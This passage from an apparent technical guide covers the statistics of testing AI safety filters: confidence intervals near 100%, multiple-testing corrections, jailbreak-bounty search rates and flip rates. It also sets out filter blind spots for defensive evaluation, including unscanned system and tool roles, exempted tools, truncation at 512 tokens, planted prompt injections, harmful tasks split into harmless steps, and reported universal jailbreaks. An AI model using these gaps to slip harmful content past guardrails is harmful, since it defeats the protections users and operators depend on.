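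With 50 prompts, each malware rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The listed rates have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, which is less than chance alone would produce if every configuration had its own prompts. The results therefore can't show which configuration is best, but averages over many configurations are more informative. The mild filter lowered the malware rate by 6.4 points on average and didn't raise it with any of the 16 system prompts.

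Abdulkadir also tried an automated search that tested 24 configurations on only 10 prompts of each kind, then rescored the best five on all 50. Using more prompts for these five was sensible, but new prompts would have given a better check than the ones already used in the full search.

### Fresh prompts and shrinkage

The simplest remedy for the winner's curse is to retest the chosen configuration on a confirmation set that wasn't used to choose it. In the example with 48 equal configurations, the winner would score about 90% on average the second time. For a filter test, the confirmation set needs new seeds, because even new rewordings of the old seeds would carry over some of the same luck. The team should also run the current configuration on the new seeds for comparison. If the team retests five finalists and again picks the highest score, the bias returns, though it is smaller.

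When prompts are scarce, a team can choose a configuration using one part of them and score it on the rest. Zhang and colleagues repeat this over many splits and average the results. Using this method on the mathematics questions with random search, they correctly determined whether tuning had helped in 42 of 44 cases, compared with 21 when they reported the best candidate's score.

Another remedy is shrinkage, which moves each estimate toward the average of similar ones. A hierarchical model does this by estimating how much the true rates vary between cells and how much of the measured variation is noise:

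shrunken estimate = average + reliability × (measured rate − average)

If all 48 configurations were equally good, their scores would vary about as much as expected by chance. The model would then estimate a reliability near zero and move the top score most of the way back to 90%.

The same method can improve estimates for single harm categories. Suppose configuration B flags 31 of 60 tool messages (52%) in one category, while its average for tool messages is 72%. With only 12 seeds, the standard error is about 11 points. If the true rates for different categories have a standard deviation of 8 points, the reliability is about one third and the shrunken estimate is 65%. The average has to come from comparable cells, since B's 99% rate on user messages is of little use for estimating its rate on tool messages.

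Shrinkage can hide a real problem if one category is unlike the others. If B's developers never trained it on that kind of harm, 52% could be closer to the truth than 65%. The team should report both numbers and write more seeds for that category.

### Whether correction hides real weaknesses

Correction reduces false positives by making real differences harder to detect, which is a serious objection to using it in safety work. Suppose a configuration has a real weakness of three standard errors in one cell. An uncorrected test would find it 85% of the time, but with Bonferroni's limit for 420 tests, the chance falls to 20%. A team could even make a known weakness statistically insignificant by adding irrelevant tests to the family. Since a false positive may take only a few hours to check, and a missed weakness may let someone get help with a weapon, testers could reasonably want to follow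 up every p-value below 0.05.

Whether to correct for multiple testing depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose 10 of the 420 tests involve real weaknesses of that size and the rest involve no difference. Without correction, the team would find 8.5 of the weaknesses on average, along with 20.5 false positives. With Bonferroni, it would find two weaknesses and almost no false positives. Dropping the correction means retesting 27 more results to find 6.5 more weaknesses, or about four retests per additional weakness. Missing a dangerous weakness is almost always worse than running four retests, so dropping the correction is better for this search.

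False positives in the test results have different consequences when a finding leads directly to a change in the live filter. If the team loosens a threshold wherever a gentler configuration seems to detect more, each false positive can let harmful messages through, so strict correction protects users. A team can reasonably use a loose limit on false positives to look for weaknesses and a strict one to announce improvements, as long as it says which is which.

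Benjamini–Hochberg is less strict than Bonferroni, but its extra findings need checking. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) compared several multiple-testing corrections on audit data with planted effects. Holm flagged almost the same results as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects than either, but a much smaller share of its flags were correct.

More data can reduce both errors. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons requires about 2.1 times as many test items as no correction to keep the same chance of finding a difference. By the same calculation, 420 comparisons would require about 2.8 times as many. Rauba and colleagues also recommend collecting more samples to make up for the correction.

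Tests need no correction for multiple comparisons when a filter must pass all of them. For example, if a team will adopt a gentler filter only if it passes a non-inferiority test in all 15 combinations of role and harm category, each test can use the ordinary 5% limit. A filter that is unacceptably worse in any one combination has at most a 5% chance of passing there, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing everywhere.

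When a result is no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, the test may have been too small. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) draws a conclusion from a corrected test only if the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a specified size. Otherwise, it reports the estimate and its interval. A safety team that did the same would still report a possible weakness when the test was too small to confirm it.

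### Errors that no correction repairs

Corrections for multiple comparisons account only for chance. If a judge wrongly favors one configuration, the advantage can appear in every cell, remain significant after every correction, and become more significant as the test gets larger. Arawjo found that significance tests on raw scores from language-model judges produce too many false positives, even when the judges agree closely with people. For yes-or-no judgments, closer agreement reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

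Abdulkadir used the same classifier to filter replies and to judge whether attacks had succeeded, and warns that both uses share its blind spots. The mild filter replaced every reply that scored 0.5 or more with a canned refusal, yet 88% to 90% of jailbreaks still counted as successful. If the judging used the same cutoff, the replies counted as successes must have been the canned refusals. The classifier may have marked these refusals as harmful because it reads the prompt along with the reply. Repeating the search with thousands of prompts and a strict correction would not fix this.

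An unrepresentative test causes a similar problem. Qwen3Guard's nine pairwise wins remained statistically significant after correcting for 45 comparisons, but it ranked fifth on Young's novel prompts.

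## Scores near 100%

A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that a test cannot separate better filters from worse ones. In the invented test, configuration B flagged 297 of the 300 harmful user messages, so a perfect filter could flag only three more. A floor effect is the same problem near 0%.

### Good filters and easy tests

A score near 100% can mean the filter is very good, or that the test is so easy that a mediocre filter would do just as well. Running a weaker filter, such as an old version or a list of forbidden words, on the same messages helps to tell which. If the weaker filter also scores near 100%, the test is easy.

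The main experiment in *MEMBRANE*, the study of a filter that learns from the messages it sees, allows this kind of check. Choi and colleagues rewrote 320 harmful requests with each of six methods, which gave six sets of 320. Their filter missed nothing in one set. Seven other defenses missed between 7.8% and 94.4% of that set, so it was not easy in general.

The test set may still have been easy for this filter, which got its perfect score after training on examples that included the same style of rewriting. When Choi and colleagues left that style out and also used fewer examples, the filter missed 15.0% of the set. In the main experiment, it missed 0.3% of another set and between 8% and 22% of each of the remaining four.

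### What 300 out of 300 allows

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate *p*. If a filter flags 300 of 300 messages, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so the standard error is zero. The interval then runs from 100% to 100%, even though the test doesn't prove that the filter never misses. For B's 297 out of 300, the same method gives 97.9% to 100.1%, which includes impossible detection rates above 100%.

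The Wilson interval fixes this by calculating the standard error from each candidate for the true rate instead of from the measured rate. It contains every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured rate. Solving for the two limits, with *z* = 1.96, gives:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a perfect score, the lower limit simplifies to *n*/(*n* + *z*²), which is 300/303.84, or 98.7%.

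The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of an approximation. It excludes any detection rate at which a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5%. For a perfect score on 300 tests, the lower limit is the detection rate *p* at which 300 detections in a row have a probability of 2.5%. Solving *p*³⁰⁰ = 0.025 gives 98.8%.

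| Result | Usual interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 297 of 300 | 97.9% to 100.1% | 97.1% to 99.7% | 97.1% to 99.8% |
| 300 of 300 | 100% to 100% | 98.7% to 100% | 98.8% to 100% |

When a test of *n* independent trials has no misses, the rule of three puts the upper 95% limit on the miss rate at about 3/*n*. If the true miss rate is *q*, the chance of no misses is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A filter that flags 300 of 300 messages could therefore have a miss rate of up to about 1%. This limit is one-sided, so it is slightly lower than the limits in the table, which allow 2.5% on each side.

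The 1% limit assumes 300 independent trials, but the user messages in the invented test come from only 60 seeds. If the five rewordings of a seed always get the same result, the test amounts to 60 trials, and the limit rises to about 4.9%. The correct limit is probably between these two. With an intracluster correlation of 0.3, the 300 messages would be equivalent to about 136 independent ones, and the limit would be about 2.2%.

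Testers can't use a perfect score to choose between these figures. When there are no misses, the clustered standard error is zero and every cluster bootstrap sample is also perfect. The testers have to estimate the correlation from other data, such as results from an earlier version of the filter that missed some of the messages.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 sets of test results, each with a known true success rate and 3 to 100 questions, to measure how often the usual 95% interval contains the true rate. It did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals came close to 95% even in the small tests, while Clopper–Pearson intervals tended to be wider than necessary.

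Their true rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so few were near the ceiling, where the usual interval does much worse. Suppose a filter truly detects 99% of harmful messages and the testers run 300 independent trials. The usual interval will leave out the true rate whenever the filter misses at most one message, and will contain it only about 80% of the time. The Wilson interval will contain it about 97% of the time.

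Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals also assume independent trials. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in clusters, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached the intended coverage at every test size. Such a model starts with a prior, an assumption about which rates are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. Their prior treats all success rates as equally likely, which is cautious for a filter that has already done well in other tests. A more optimistic prior would narrow the interval without adding any evidence from the test.

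Choi and colleagues found 0 misses in 320 requests, but they write that a printed 0.0 "should not be read as a guarantee". Their Wilson interval for the miss rate extends up to 1.2%. They ran the filter three times on the same 320 requests but counted each request once, because the repeated runs were not independent. Counting all 960 decisions would have lowered the upper limit to 0.4% without adding any new requests. The 1.2% limit applies only to requests rewritten in that one style.

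### Zeros and tiny cells

The same reasoning applies to a filter that flags nothing. A result of 0 out of 300 is consistent with a detection rate of up to about 1%, and 0 out of 19 with a rate of up to about 15%. This reasoning doesn't apply to the system role's zeros in the invented test, because neither configuration scans that role.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026) report results from very small samples in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, a November case study of defenses for AI agents. They ran PromptGuard, a scanner that looks for text meant to hijack an agent, on three kinds of stored text. It blocked none of 19 bundles, each made by joining all the files from one attack scenario. Of five shorter examples, it blocked one of the four harmful ones and did not block the harmless one. It blocked all three positive controls, which were blatant attacks that any working scanner of this type should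 block.

| Harmful text | Blocked | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attack bundles | 0 of 19 | 0% to 17.6% |
| Shorter examples | 1 of 4 | 0.6% to 80.6% |
| Positive controls | 3 of 3 | 29.2% to 100% |

The positive controls are still useful. If the scanner had been switched off or wrongly connected, it would have blocked none of them, and the 0 out of 19 result would not have been evidence about its ability. But controls show only that a filter responds, not how much it detects. Blocking three out of three is compatible with a detection rate of 30% even on blatant attacks, and the rate on subtler ones could be far lower.

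Singh and Srinivasa also ran the same classifier without the scanner's preprocessing, and a classifier from another company. Each setup flagged all three controls and none of the 19 bundles. They differed only on the five shorter examples, where the scanner flagged one, the classifier without preprocessing flagged none, and the other company's classifier flagged three. A test made only of the bundles and controls would have shown no difference between the setups, because every text was either too hard or too easy for all of them.

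The controls also do not rule out one explanation for the 0 out of 19. The scanner read at most 512 tokens (word fragments) of each text, and Singh and Srinivasa did not record which bundles it cut short. If the harmful part came after the cut, the scanner never read it. A control as long as the bundles, with the blatant attack at the end, would have tested for this.

A count of zero harms can also make a defense look better than it is. In the same study, no harm was observed in 36 attack runs when a sandbox cut the agent off from the network. Singh and Srinivasa give an upper limit of about 8% for the harm rate. But the runs were 18 scenarios run twice each, so if the two runs of a scenario always agree, the limit is about 15%. Without any defense, only 12 of the 36 runs led to harm, so the sandbox may have had nothing to prevent in the other 24.

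### Telling 99.0% from 99.5%

A filter that detects 99.5% of harmful messages lets through half as many as one that detects 99.0%. For an 80% chance of finding such a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each configuration needs this many independent trials:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The result is about 4,700. The invented test has 300 per cell, so the testers would expect about three misses from the weaker filter and one or two from the stronger. With counts this small, a significant result would need about six misses from one filter and none from the other, so the test would have only about a 2% chance of finding the difference.

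Results vary less near 100% than near 50%, where detecting a gap of half a percentage point would take about 157,000 trials. Few people would care about a gap that small at 50%, but near 100% it can mean half as many misses. Each time the miss rate falls tenfold, detecting a halving of it takes about ten times as many trials.

| Detection rates | Miss rates | Trials per configuration |
|---|---|---|
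| 60% and 80% | 40% and 20% | about 80 |
| 90% and 95% | 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 99.0% and 99.5% | 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 99.90% and 99.95% | 0.1% and 0.05% | about 47,000 |

Sending both filters the same messages can reduce these numbers. In the best case, where the stronger filter catches every message the weaker filter catches and half of those the weaker filter misses, about 1,600 messages would be enough for the 99.0% and 99.5% filters. Using several rewordings per seed increases the numbers. With five rewordings and a correlation of 0.3, an unpaired test would need about 10,300 messages per configuration, from more than 2,000 seeds.

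Few teams can write that many realistic harmful requests, so a test near its ceiling will usually find no significant difference between two filters.

### Points, odds and misses

Did configuration B improve more on user messages or on tool messages? The answer depends on the scale.

| Message role | A | B | Gain in points | Odds ratio | Misses, A to B | Fall in misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
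| User | 97.0% | 99.0% | 2 | 3.1 | 9 to 3 | 67% |
| Assistant | 92.0% | 95.0% | 3 | 1.7 | 24 to 15 | 38% |
| Tool | 60.0% | 72.0% | 12 | 1.7 | 120 to 84 | 30% |

B gained six times as many percentage points on tool messages as on user messages, but it improved more on user messages when measured by the odds of detection, which are the number of hits per miss. The odds rose from 32 to 99 on user messages, or about 3.1-fold, and from 1.5 to 2.6 on tool messages, or about 1.7-fold.

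Both scales are correct, but they measure different things. Points show how many more harmful messages the filter would catch out of a given number. For every 1,000 harmful messages like those in the test, B catches 20 more than A in the user role and 120 more in the tool role. If live traffic contained equal numbers of harmful user and tool messages, the improvement on tool messages would prevent six times as many misses as the improvement on user messages.

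The odds ratio and the fall in misses are better suited to judging filters against an attacker who keeps trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of getting through, an attacker would need about 33 user messages on average to get past A and 100 to get past B. With tool messages, the average would rise only from 2.5 to 3.6. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from failures, but this shows why a two-point gain near 100% can matter more than a twelve-point gain at a lower detection rate.

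In either case, it is better to compare filters by their misses than by their passes, because misses are what do harm. On user messages, A misses three times as many as B, even though B's pass count is only 2% higher. Near 100%, any relative increase in passes is small. A filter that flags 97% can increase its passes by only 3%, even if it eliminates every miss.

Ratios of small counts are very uncertain, though. The threefold improvement on user messages is based on nine misses versus three. Even if all the trials were independent, a rough 95% interval for the odds ratio would run from 0.8 to 11, which includes 1 (no improvement). The interval for tool messages, 1.2 to 2.4, is much narrower because it is based on 204 misses. These results therefore don't establish that B improved more on user messages, even on the odds scale. Reporting the raw miss counts with any ratio lets readers see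 this uncertainty.

### When a test saturates

A team whose filter flags nearly everything in a test can keep the test for catching regressions, but it needs another way to measure progress, and the obvious choice is a harder test. The easiest way to build one is from messages that the current filter missed, but this biases comparisons between that filter and others.

A hard set built from one filter's misses biases the comparison against that filter. In the invented test, A missed nine user messages, and B caught eight of them, so on a hard set built from those nine, A would score 0% and B 89%. B missed three messages, and A caught two of them, so on a hard set built from those three, B would score 0% and A 67%. Testers can avoid this bias by selecting hard messages with a third filter, or by asking people to write difficult requests without seeing either filter's results.

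Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* tested filters on about 7,000 hard exchanges in which people had tried to get harmful answers out of the company's models. The test excluded anyone whose attempts had been used to train the filters. The best probe of the protected model's internal activity missed about 1.4% of the attacks. Its detection rate was therefore close to 100%, but 1.4% of 7,000 is nearly 100 misses, enough to compare different designs. The effective sample size is smaller than 7,000 because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other.

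Testers can also look at the scores behind the flags. Suppose a filter flags any message that scores above 0.5. It will flag 300 of 300 test messages whether they score around 0.98 or around 0.55, but with scores around 0.55 it is much more likely to miss a slightly different wording. If an update lowers the average score from 0.98 to 0.7, the team can see the change before any message falls below the threshold.

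A classifier's scores are also informative when it detects no attacks. When Singh and Srinivasa ran PromptGuard's classifier directly, it rated all 19 attack bundles harmless with scores of at least 0.991 out of 1, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught them.

A score of 0.98 doesn't mean the filter is right 98% of the time, and Singh and Srinivasa caution that their scores are not calibrated estimates of harm. Scores from two different classifiers may not be comparable at all. Scores work best for comparing versions of one filter on the same messages, though a retrained version may use the scale differently. The team should also check the scores of harmless messages, in case the update has shifted every score.

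### Counting failures per hour of expert search

When a filter stops nearly every message on a fixed list, a team can pay skilled people to break it and measure how long they take. This is a form of red teaming, or attacking one's own system to find weaknesses. The team then measures serious failures per hour, or per thousand attempts, instead of the share of messages the filter catches.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an early large example, tested filters on the input and output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that gets detailed answers to most of the harmful questions in a field. The participants had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours searching, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417,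 because the company had to infer the time from usage logs and participants' reports.

No participant got answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. When the answers had to be about as detailed as the unprotected model's, nobody got more than six. Participants did extract some harmful information, so the lack of a universal jailbreak does not mean the filter caught everything. One apparent success came from an error in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending text after the filter had fired. Testing the classifier directly with a fixed list of messages would not have revealed that error.

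The prototype also refused far too many requests for a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version on a smaller model and tested it on a fixed set of attacks. The model refused more than 95% of them with the filters and 14% without. This was a different system from the one in the search, so neither result can substitute for the other.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* made the search measure more precise. It defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Each system's rate is the number of such vulnerabilities divided by the number of queries the searchers sent. The last column gives exact 95% intervals, calculated on the assumption that the discoveries are independent.

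| System | Queries | Vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One filter reading the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cheap filter, then an expensive one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

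The production system has about a quarter of the oldest system's rate, and it refused less live traffic (0.050% against 0.073%), so it did not get its lower rate by flagging more. But the ranges for the two rates overlap heavily. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the production system would have one or none of the 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time by chance.

The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed during the program. *Constitutional Classifiers++* argues that the choice of model matters little, because earlier work found that how hard a system is to break depends mostly on its filter. That argument doesn't cover the change in payments, which could affect who takes part and how hard they try.

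In about 1,736 hours of searching, nobody in the program found an attack that got the production system to answer all eight questions. The rule of three applies to hours as well as trials, so if such discoveries arrived at a constant rate, finding none in 1,736 hours would be consistent with a rate of up to about one per 580 hours. A constant rate is a generous assumption, since searchers learn as they go and one person's discovery can help the next.

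The result also depends on who is searching. Nobody in the bounty program found an attack that got the two-stage system in the third row to answer every question either, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The results of an hour of search in 2025 therefore don't reliably predict what an hour of search would find with the much stronger AI tools of late 2026.

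One vulnerability in 198,000 queries does not imply a detection rate of 99.9995%. The queries include exploratory questions, failed variations and harmless messages, so the filter should not have flagged all of them. The vulnerability is a method that anyone who has it can use thousands of times, so it is not equivalent to one missed message. The filter can also let through many single harmful answers that would not appear in the count, if no one approach works on more than five questions.

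A search rate measures how much work it takes to find a serious weakness. For a company worried about a few determined attackers, this may matter more than the detection rate. But the detection rate also depends on how often people use the weaknesses they find and on ordinary harmful requests that involve no search. A filter that takes 1,000 hours to break could miss most of the harmful requests it receives if a working method became public.

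## How results vary by message role

In the invented test, configuration B flagged 99% of the harmful texts when they arrived as user messages, 72% of the same texts as tool messages and none of them as system messages. The drop to 72% reflects weaker detection, but B flagged no system messages because it never scans them. Before comparing results by role, testers need to know which roles the filter scans.

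### Which roles get scanned

Developers can attach Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's filter service, to requests they send through the Converse API. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, the filter then checks the text of prompts and model replies. It doesn't check tool results, tool definitions, or the arguments the model writes when it calls a tool. It checks the system prompt only if the developer marks it for checking.

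Once a developer marks any block in the conversation's messages, the filter skips the unmarked blocks. Marking only the newest user message therefore turns off the checks on all earlier messages. According to the same page, however, a word filter still catches a banned word in unmarked text, so testers can't assume that unmarked text is never checked.

Lakera, a company that sells filters for AI agents, lists system and developer messages as trusted in *Screening Agent Conversations* and does not screen them. Its filter screens user, assistant and tool messages, but only in the most recent exchange in the request. Lakera expects the application to have sent earlier messages for screening when they were new.

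| Part of the request | AWS filter with Converse | Lakera filter |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Only if marked | No |
| User messages | Yes, but only marked blocks once any are marked | In the last interaction |
| Model's replies | Yes | In the last interaction |
| Tool-call arguments | No | In the last interaction, with fewer detectors |
| Tool results | No | In the last interaction |
| Tool definitions | No | On every request, if the customer turns this on |

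A filter may scan part of a conversation without having the relevant detector for it. Lakera's content moderation can run on user messages, replies and tool results, but not on tool-call arguments. Lakera can check those arguments only for leaked data, dangerous actions and forbidden tools, so a tester who put a violent threat in them would probably record no detections.

The software around a filter also affects what it scans. The program agentgateway, which passes requests from applications to models, sends the system prompt, message text and tool results to AWS's filter by default. For ordinary chat requests on Azure, the only input Microsoft checks for its four categories of harmful content is the latest user message. Its checks on tool calls and tool results are available only for agents. In Microsoft's example, an agent's owner has set up violence checks on user input and final output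 but not on tools, so violent content in a tool result is not scanned.

Adding the missing checks can introduce new differences between roles. The sample code in AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* checks tool arguments and tool results separately from the model. It checks an argument only if it is plain text, so it would still skip text inside a list. It also checks tool results under the rules for model output but user messages under the rules for input, so a team using it to compare those two roles would also be comparing two sets of rules.

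### Zeros from unscanned roles

The system role's 0 out of 300 is what statisticians call a structural zero, a count that could only have been zero. The detection rate for that role is exactly zero until someone changes the configuration, so it doesn't need an upper limit from the rule of three. That limit is for sampling zeros, where the filter could have flagged something but happened not to.

Averaging structural zeros with real results makes both configurations look worse at detection. With the 300 system messages included, A's detection rate falls from 83.0% to 62.3% (747 of 1,200) and B's from 88.7% to 66.5% (798 of 1,200). The gap between them shrinks from 5.7 points to 4.3. On harmless messages, the same averaging makes both configurations look better. If the testers added 1,000 harmless system messages to the 1,000 harmless user messages, A's false-alarm rate would drop from 1% to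 0.5% and B's from 4% to 2%, with no improvement in either classifier.

A team should leave the unscanned role out when measuring how well the classifier recognizes harm, but include it, weighted by its share of live harmful messages, when measuring how much harm the whole system catches. If 10% of harmful messages arrived in the unscanned system role, neither configuration could detect more than 90% of them overall, however good its classifier.

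Some products record enough to identify structural zeros. AWS can return a trace that reports how many characters the filter checked. In its example, the filter checked 39 of 72 characters, the exact length of the one marked sentence. Lakera can return a list of the detectors that ran, including those that found nothing, so an empty list means no detector ran. For other products, testers can send a blatant attack in every role. If the filter flags the attack as a user message but not as a system message, the filter probably doesn't scan system messages.

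Structural zeros can also appear after testing. Lakera's customers can exempt a tool whose definition keeps raising false alarms. The exemption depends only on the tool's name and description, so if someone later hides an attack in the tool's parameters, the detector skips it.

Sampling zeros can also distort an average. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) ran an AI agent in four simulated workplaces where attackers had planted instructions in the data it read. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded in 45 of 949 runs (4.7%). But 560 of those runs were in one workplace where no attack succeeded, and the rate in the other three was 11.6%. Ray therefore compared runs with and without a filter inside each workplace before combining the results. This method gives no weight to a workplace where no attack succeeded under either condition.

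### Why detection differs among scanned roles

Filters can do worse in one message role than another for several reasons. Their developers may have trained them mostly on user prompts and model replies. Surrounding text, such as a long web page, can make a harmful sentence harder to detect. The type of harm may also differ, since a user may ask for something dangerous, while a tool result may contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. Published comparisons often don't separate these causes.

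Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, on two sets of examples. It flagged 85% of the violations in a curated set of tool calls, but only 54% of the attackers' instructions from AgentDojo, a public test of attacks planted in tool content. The false-alarm rates were 9% and 10%, so a different threshold can't explain the gap.

The 31-point gap does not measure how much harder harmful text is to detect when it arrives through a tool, because neither set contained the same text in two roles. The curated examples were complete tool calls, while the AgentDojo examples were bare instructions without the tool content that would normally surround them. The harms differed too. Some planted instructions look ordinary, and following them is harmful only because the user never asked for it. Ray suggests that Llama Guard's categories of harmful content only partly cover such violations. The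 sample was also small, with 35 planted instructions, so the 95% Wilson interval for the 54% runs from about 38% to 70%.

Context can affect results even when the message role stays the same. In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,653 harmful tasks for agents and split each into steps that look harmless individually. They then gave guard models the first step alone, the first two steps, and so on.

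| Guard model | First step | First two | First three | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 4.1% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | 2.3% | 5.3% | 11.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.9% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

Feng and colleagues also report that Llama Guard 3 flagged 35.0% of tasks when given four steps. That figure covers only the 1,296 tasks with at least four steps, so it doesn't show that detection fell from 35% to 27% when the model was given the remaining steps.

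A filter that receives one message at a time would often have only as much information as the guard models had after the first step. But the experiment included no harmless tasks of similar length, so the rise as steps were added could also come from guard models flagging any longer text more often. The two sizes of Qwen3Guard ended up almost equal, which Feng and colleagues interpret as a sign that training data, not model size, limits detection. Their results don't compare message roles, because the guard models read only the task's steps, not tool results.

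### Flip rates

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, measured the effect of context without needing labels. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. Harmless documents shouldn't change whether a question is harmful, so a filter should give the same verdict with and without them. The flip rate is the share of cases in which it doesn't:

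flip rate = cases where the verdict changes / all cases

One study tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without five passages from Wikipedia. Adding the passages flipped, on average, 10.9% of verdicts when the guard models judged the question and 8.4% when they judged a model's reply to it.

Because the flip rate needs no labels, an operator could measure it on live traffic. It also gives a lower bound on the filter's errors. If the correct verdict is the same with and without the documents, every flip means that one of the two verdicts is wrong, so the error rates with and without the documents must add up to at least the flip rate. With a flip rate of 10.9%, at least one of them is 5.45% or more. A low flip rate doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a filter that flags nothing has a flip rate of zero.

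The flip rate also doesn't show whether verdicts got better or worse, which can only be measured with labels. On the harmful questions, 72% of flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, compared with only 33% on 1,569 harmless questions. The documents seem to have pushed the guard models toward "safe", which caused more misses and fewer false alarms. For Llama Guard 4, 24% of verdicts on harmful questions flipped and about 90% of those flips were for the worse, so its miss rate rose by roughly 19 points.

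These results concern context rather than message role. She et al. put the documents and the question together in the user's query, which changed the text's length and subject at the same time. Length is probably not the main cause of the flips, because a single document produced many and adding more had little further effect. The effect of topic varied by model, with random documents causing fewer flips than relevant ones in some and more in others.

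In the invented test, the totals show that the flip rate between roles is between 27% and 29%. B flagged 297 of 300 texts as user messages and 216 as tool messages, so at least 81 verdicts changed. At most 87 changed, if B flagged as tool messages all three texts it had missed as user messages.

### The same text in every role

Testers can isolate the effect of a role by putting identical text in each one and keeping the rest of the conversation the same. The invented test does this with every text, so differences in wording can't explain why B detects 99% of user messages and 72% of tool messages. Testers should analyze the results for each text as pairs.

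Ray ran a version of this design with 123 tasks, each presented as a pair of cases. The agent proposed the same action on the same instruction in both cases, but the instruction came from the user in one and from a tool's output in the other. Under Ray's rule, only users may authorize actions, so the second case was a violation. A language model with 7 billion parameters, acting as the judge, gave the violation a higher risk score in 116 pairs, the same score in six and a lower score in one. A 3-billion-parameter model scored the violation higher in only 15 pairs and gave both cases the same score in the other 108. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, gave both cases the same score in all 123 pairs.

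A filter meant to detect hijacked agents should give different verdicts on the same text in different message roles, so a flip rate of zero, meaning that no verdict changes with the role, would be a failure. A filter for bomb-making instructions should usually give the same verdict regardless of role. Testers need to decide which case applies before they count a difference between roles as an error.

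Testing identical text in different roles can still mislead if the text is natural in one role and strange in another. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, Li (2026) tested injection detectors, which look for text meant to take over an agent, by placing the same short, harmless user queries in user messages and in tool output. A general language model used for reference wrongly flagged 3.3% of the queries when they appeared in user messages and 25.0% when they appeared in tool output. Li's first report recommended setting a separate threshold for each channel.

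Li then repeated the test with 120 passages of the kind that tools return, such as forum posts and encyclopedia paragraphs. This time, the reference model and JEV, one of the two specialized detectors, had no false alarms in either role. The false-alarm rate of the other detector, LAYA, went from 6.7% to 10.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The original effect had come from putting a short search query where an agent would expect an email, and Li withdrew the general recommendation.

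The same experiment showed that surrounding text can affect some detectors more than others. LAYA caught 71% to 83% of attacks that stood alone but only 48% to 51% of those inside a longer passage. JEV caught about 90% of both kinds. A test made only of short, isolated attacks would not have revealed LAYA's weakness.

A fuller test would put both user-written and tool-returned texts in both the user and tool roles, with harmful and harmless versions of each. The invented test has only user-style requests, so B's detection rate for harmful text inside a real web page may not be 72%. Its harmless messages were all user messages, and Li's first result shows how much the false-alarm rate could differ in other roles.

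### Weighting the roles

The overall detection rate depends on how many harmful messages arrive in each role:

overall detection rate = Σ over roles of (share of harmful messages in the role × detection rate in the role)

The invented test gives the three scanned roles equal weight. Suppose that in an agent product, 20% of harmful messages are user messages, 10% are assistant messages and 70% are tool messages. A's overall rate would fall from 83.0% to 70.6%, and B's would fall from 88.7% to 79.7%. B's lead would grow from 5.7 to 9.1 points, because B's largest advantage is on tool messages.

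Changing the weights also changes the margin of error for the overall rate. The margin for B's tool messages was 9.9 points after accounting for the shared seeds. At a weight of 70%, these messages alone contribute about 7 points to the overall margin, which was 4.7 points under equal weights. The simplest way to calculate the new margin is to find a weighted rate for each of the 60 seeds and use the variation among those rates.

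*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes the same idea in general terms, as a way to estimate performance on one population using data from another. The method works only where the two populations overlap, so weighting cannot supply a detection rate for a role that the testers never tried. The method also assumes that the detection rate within each role is the same in the test as in live use.

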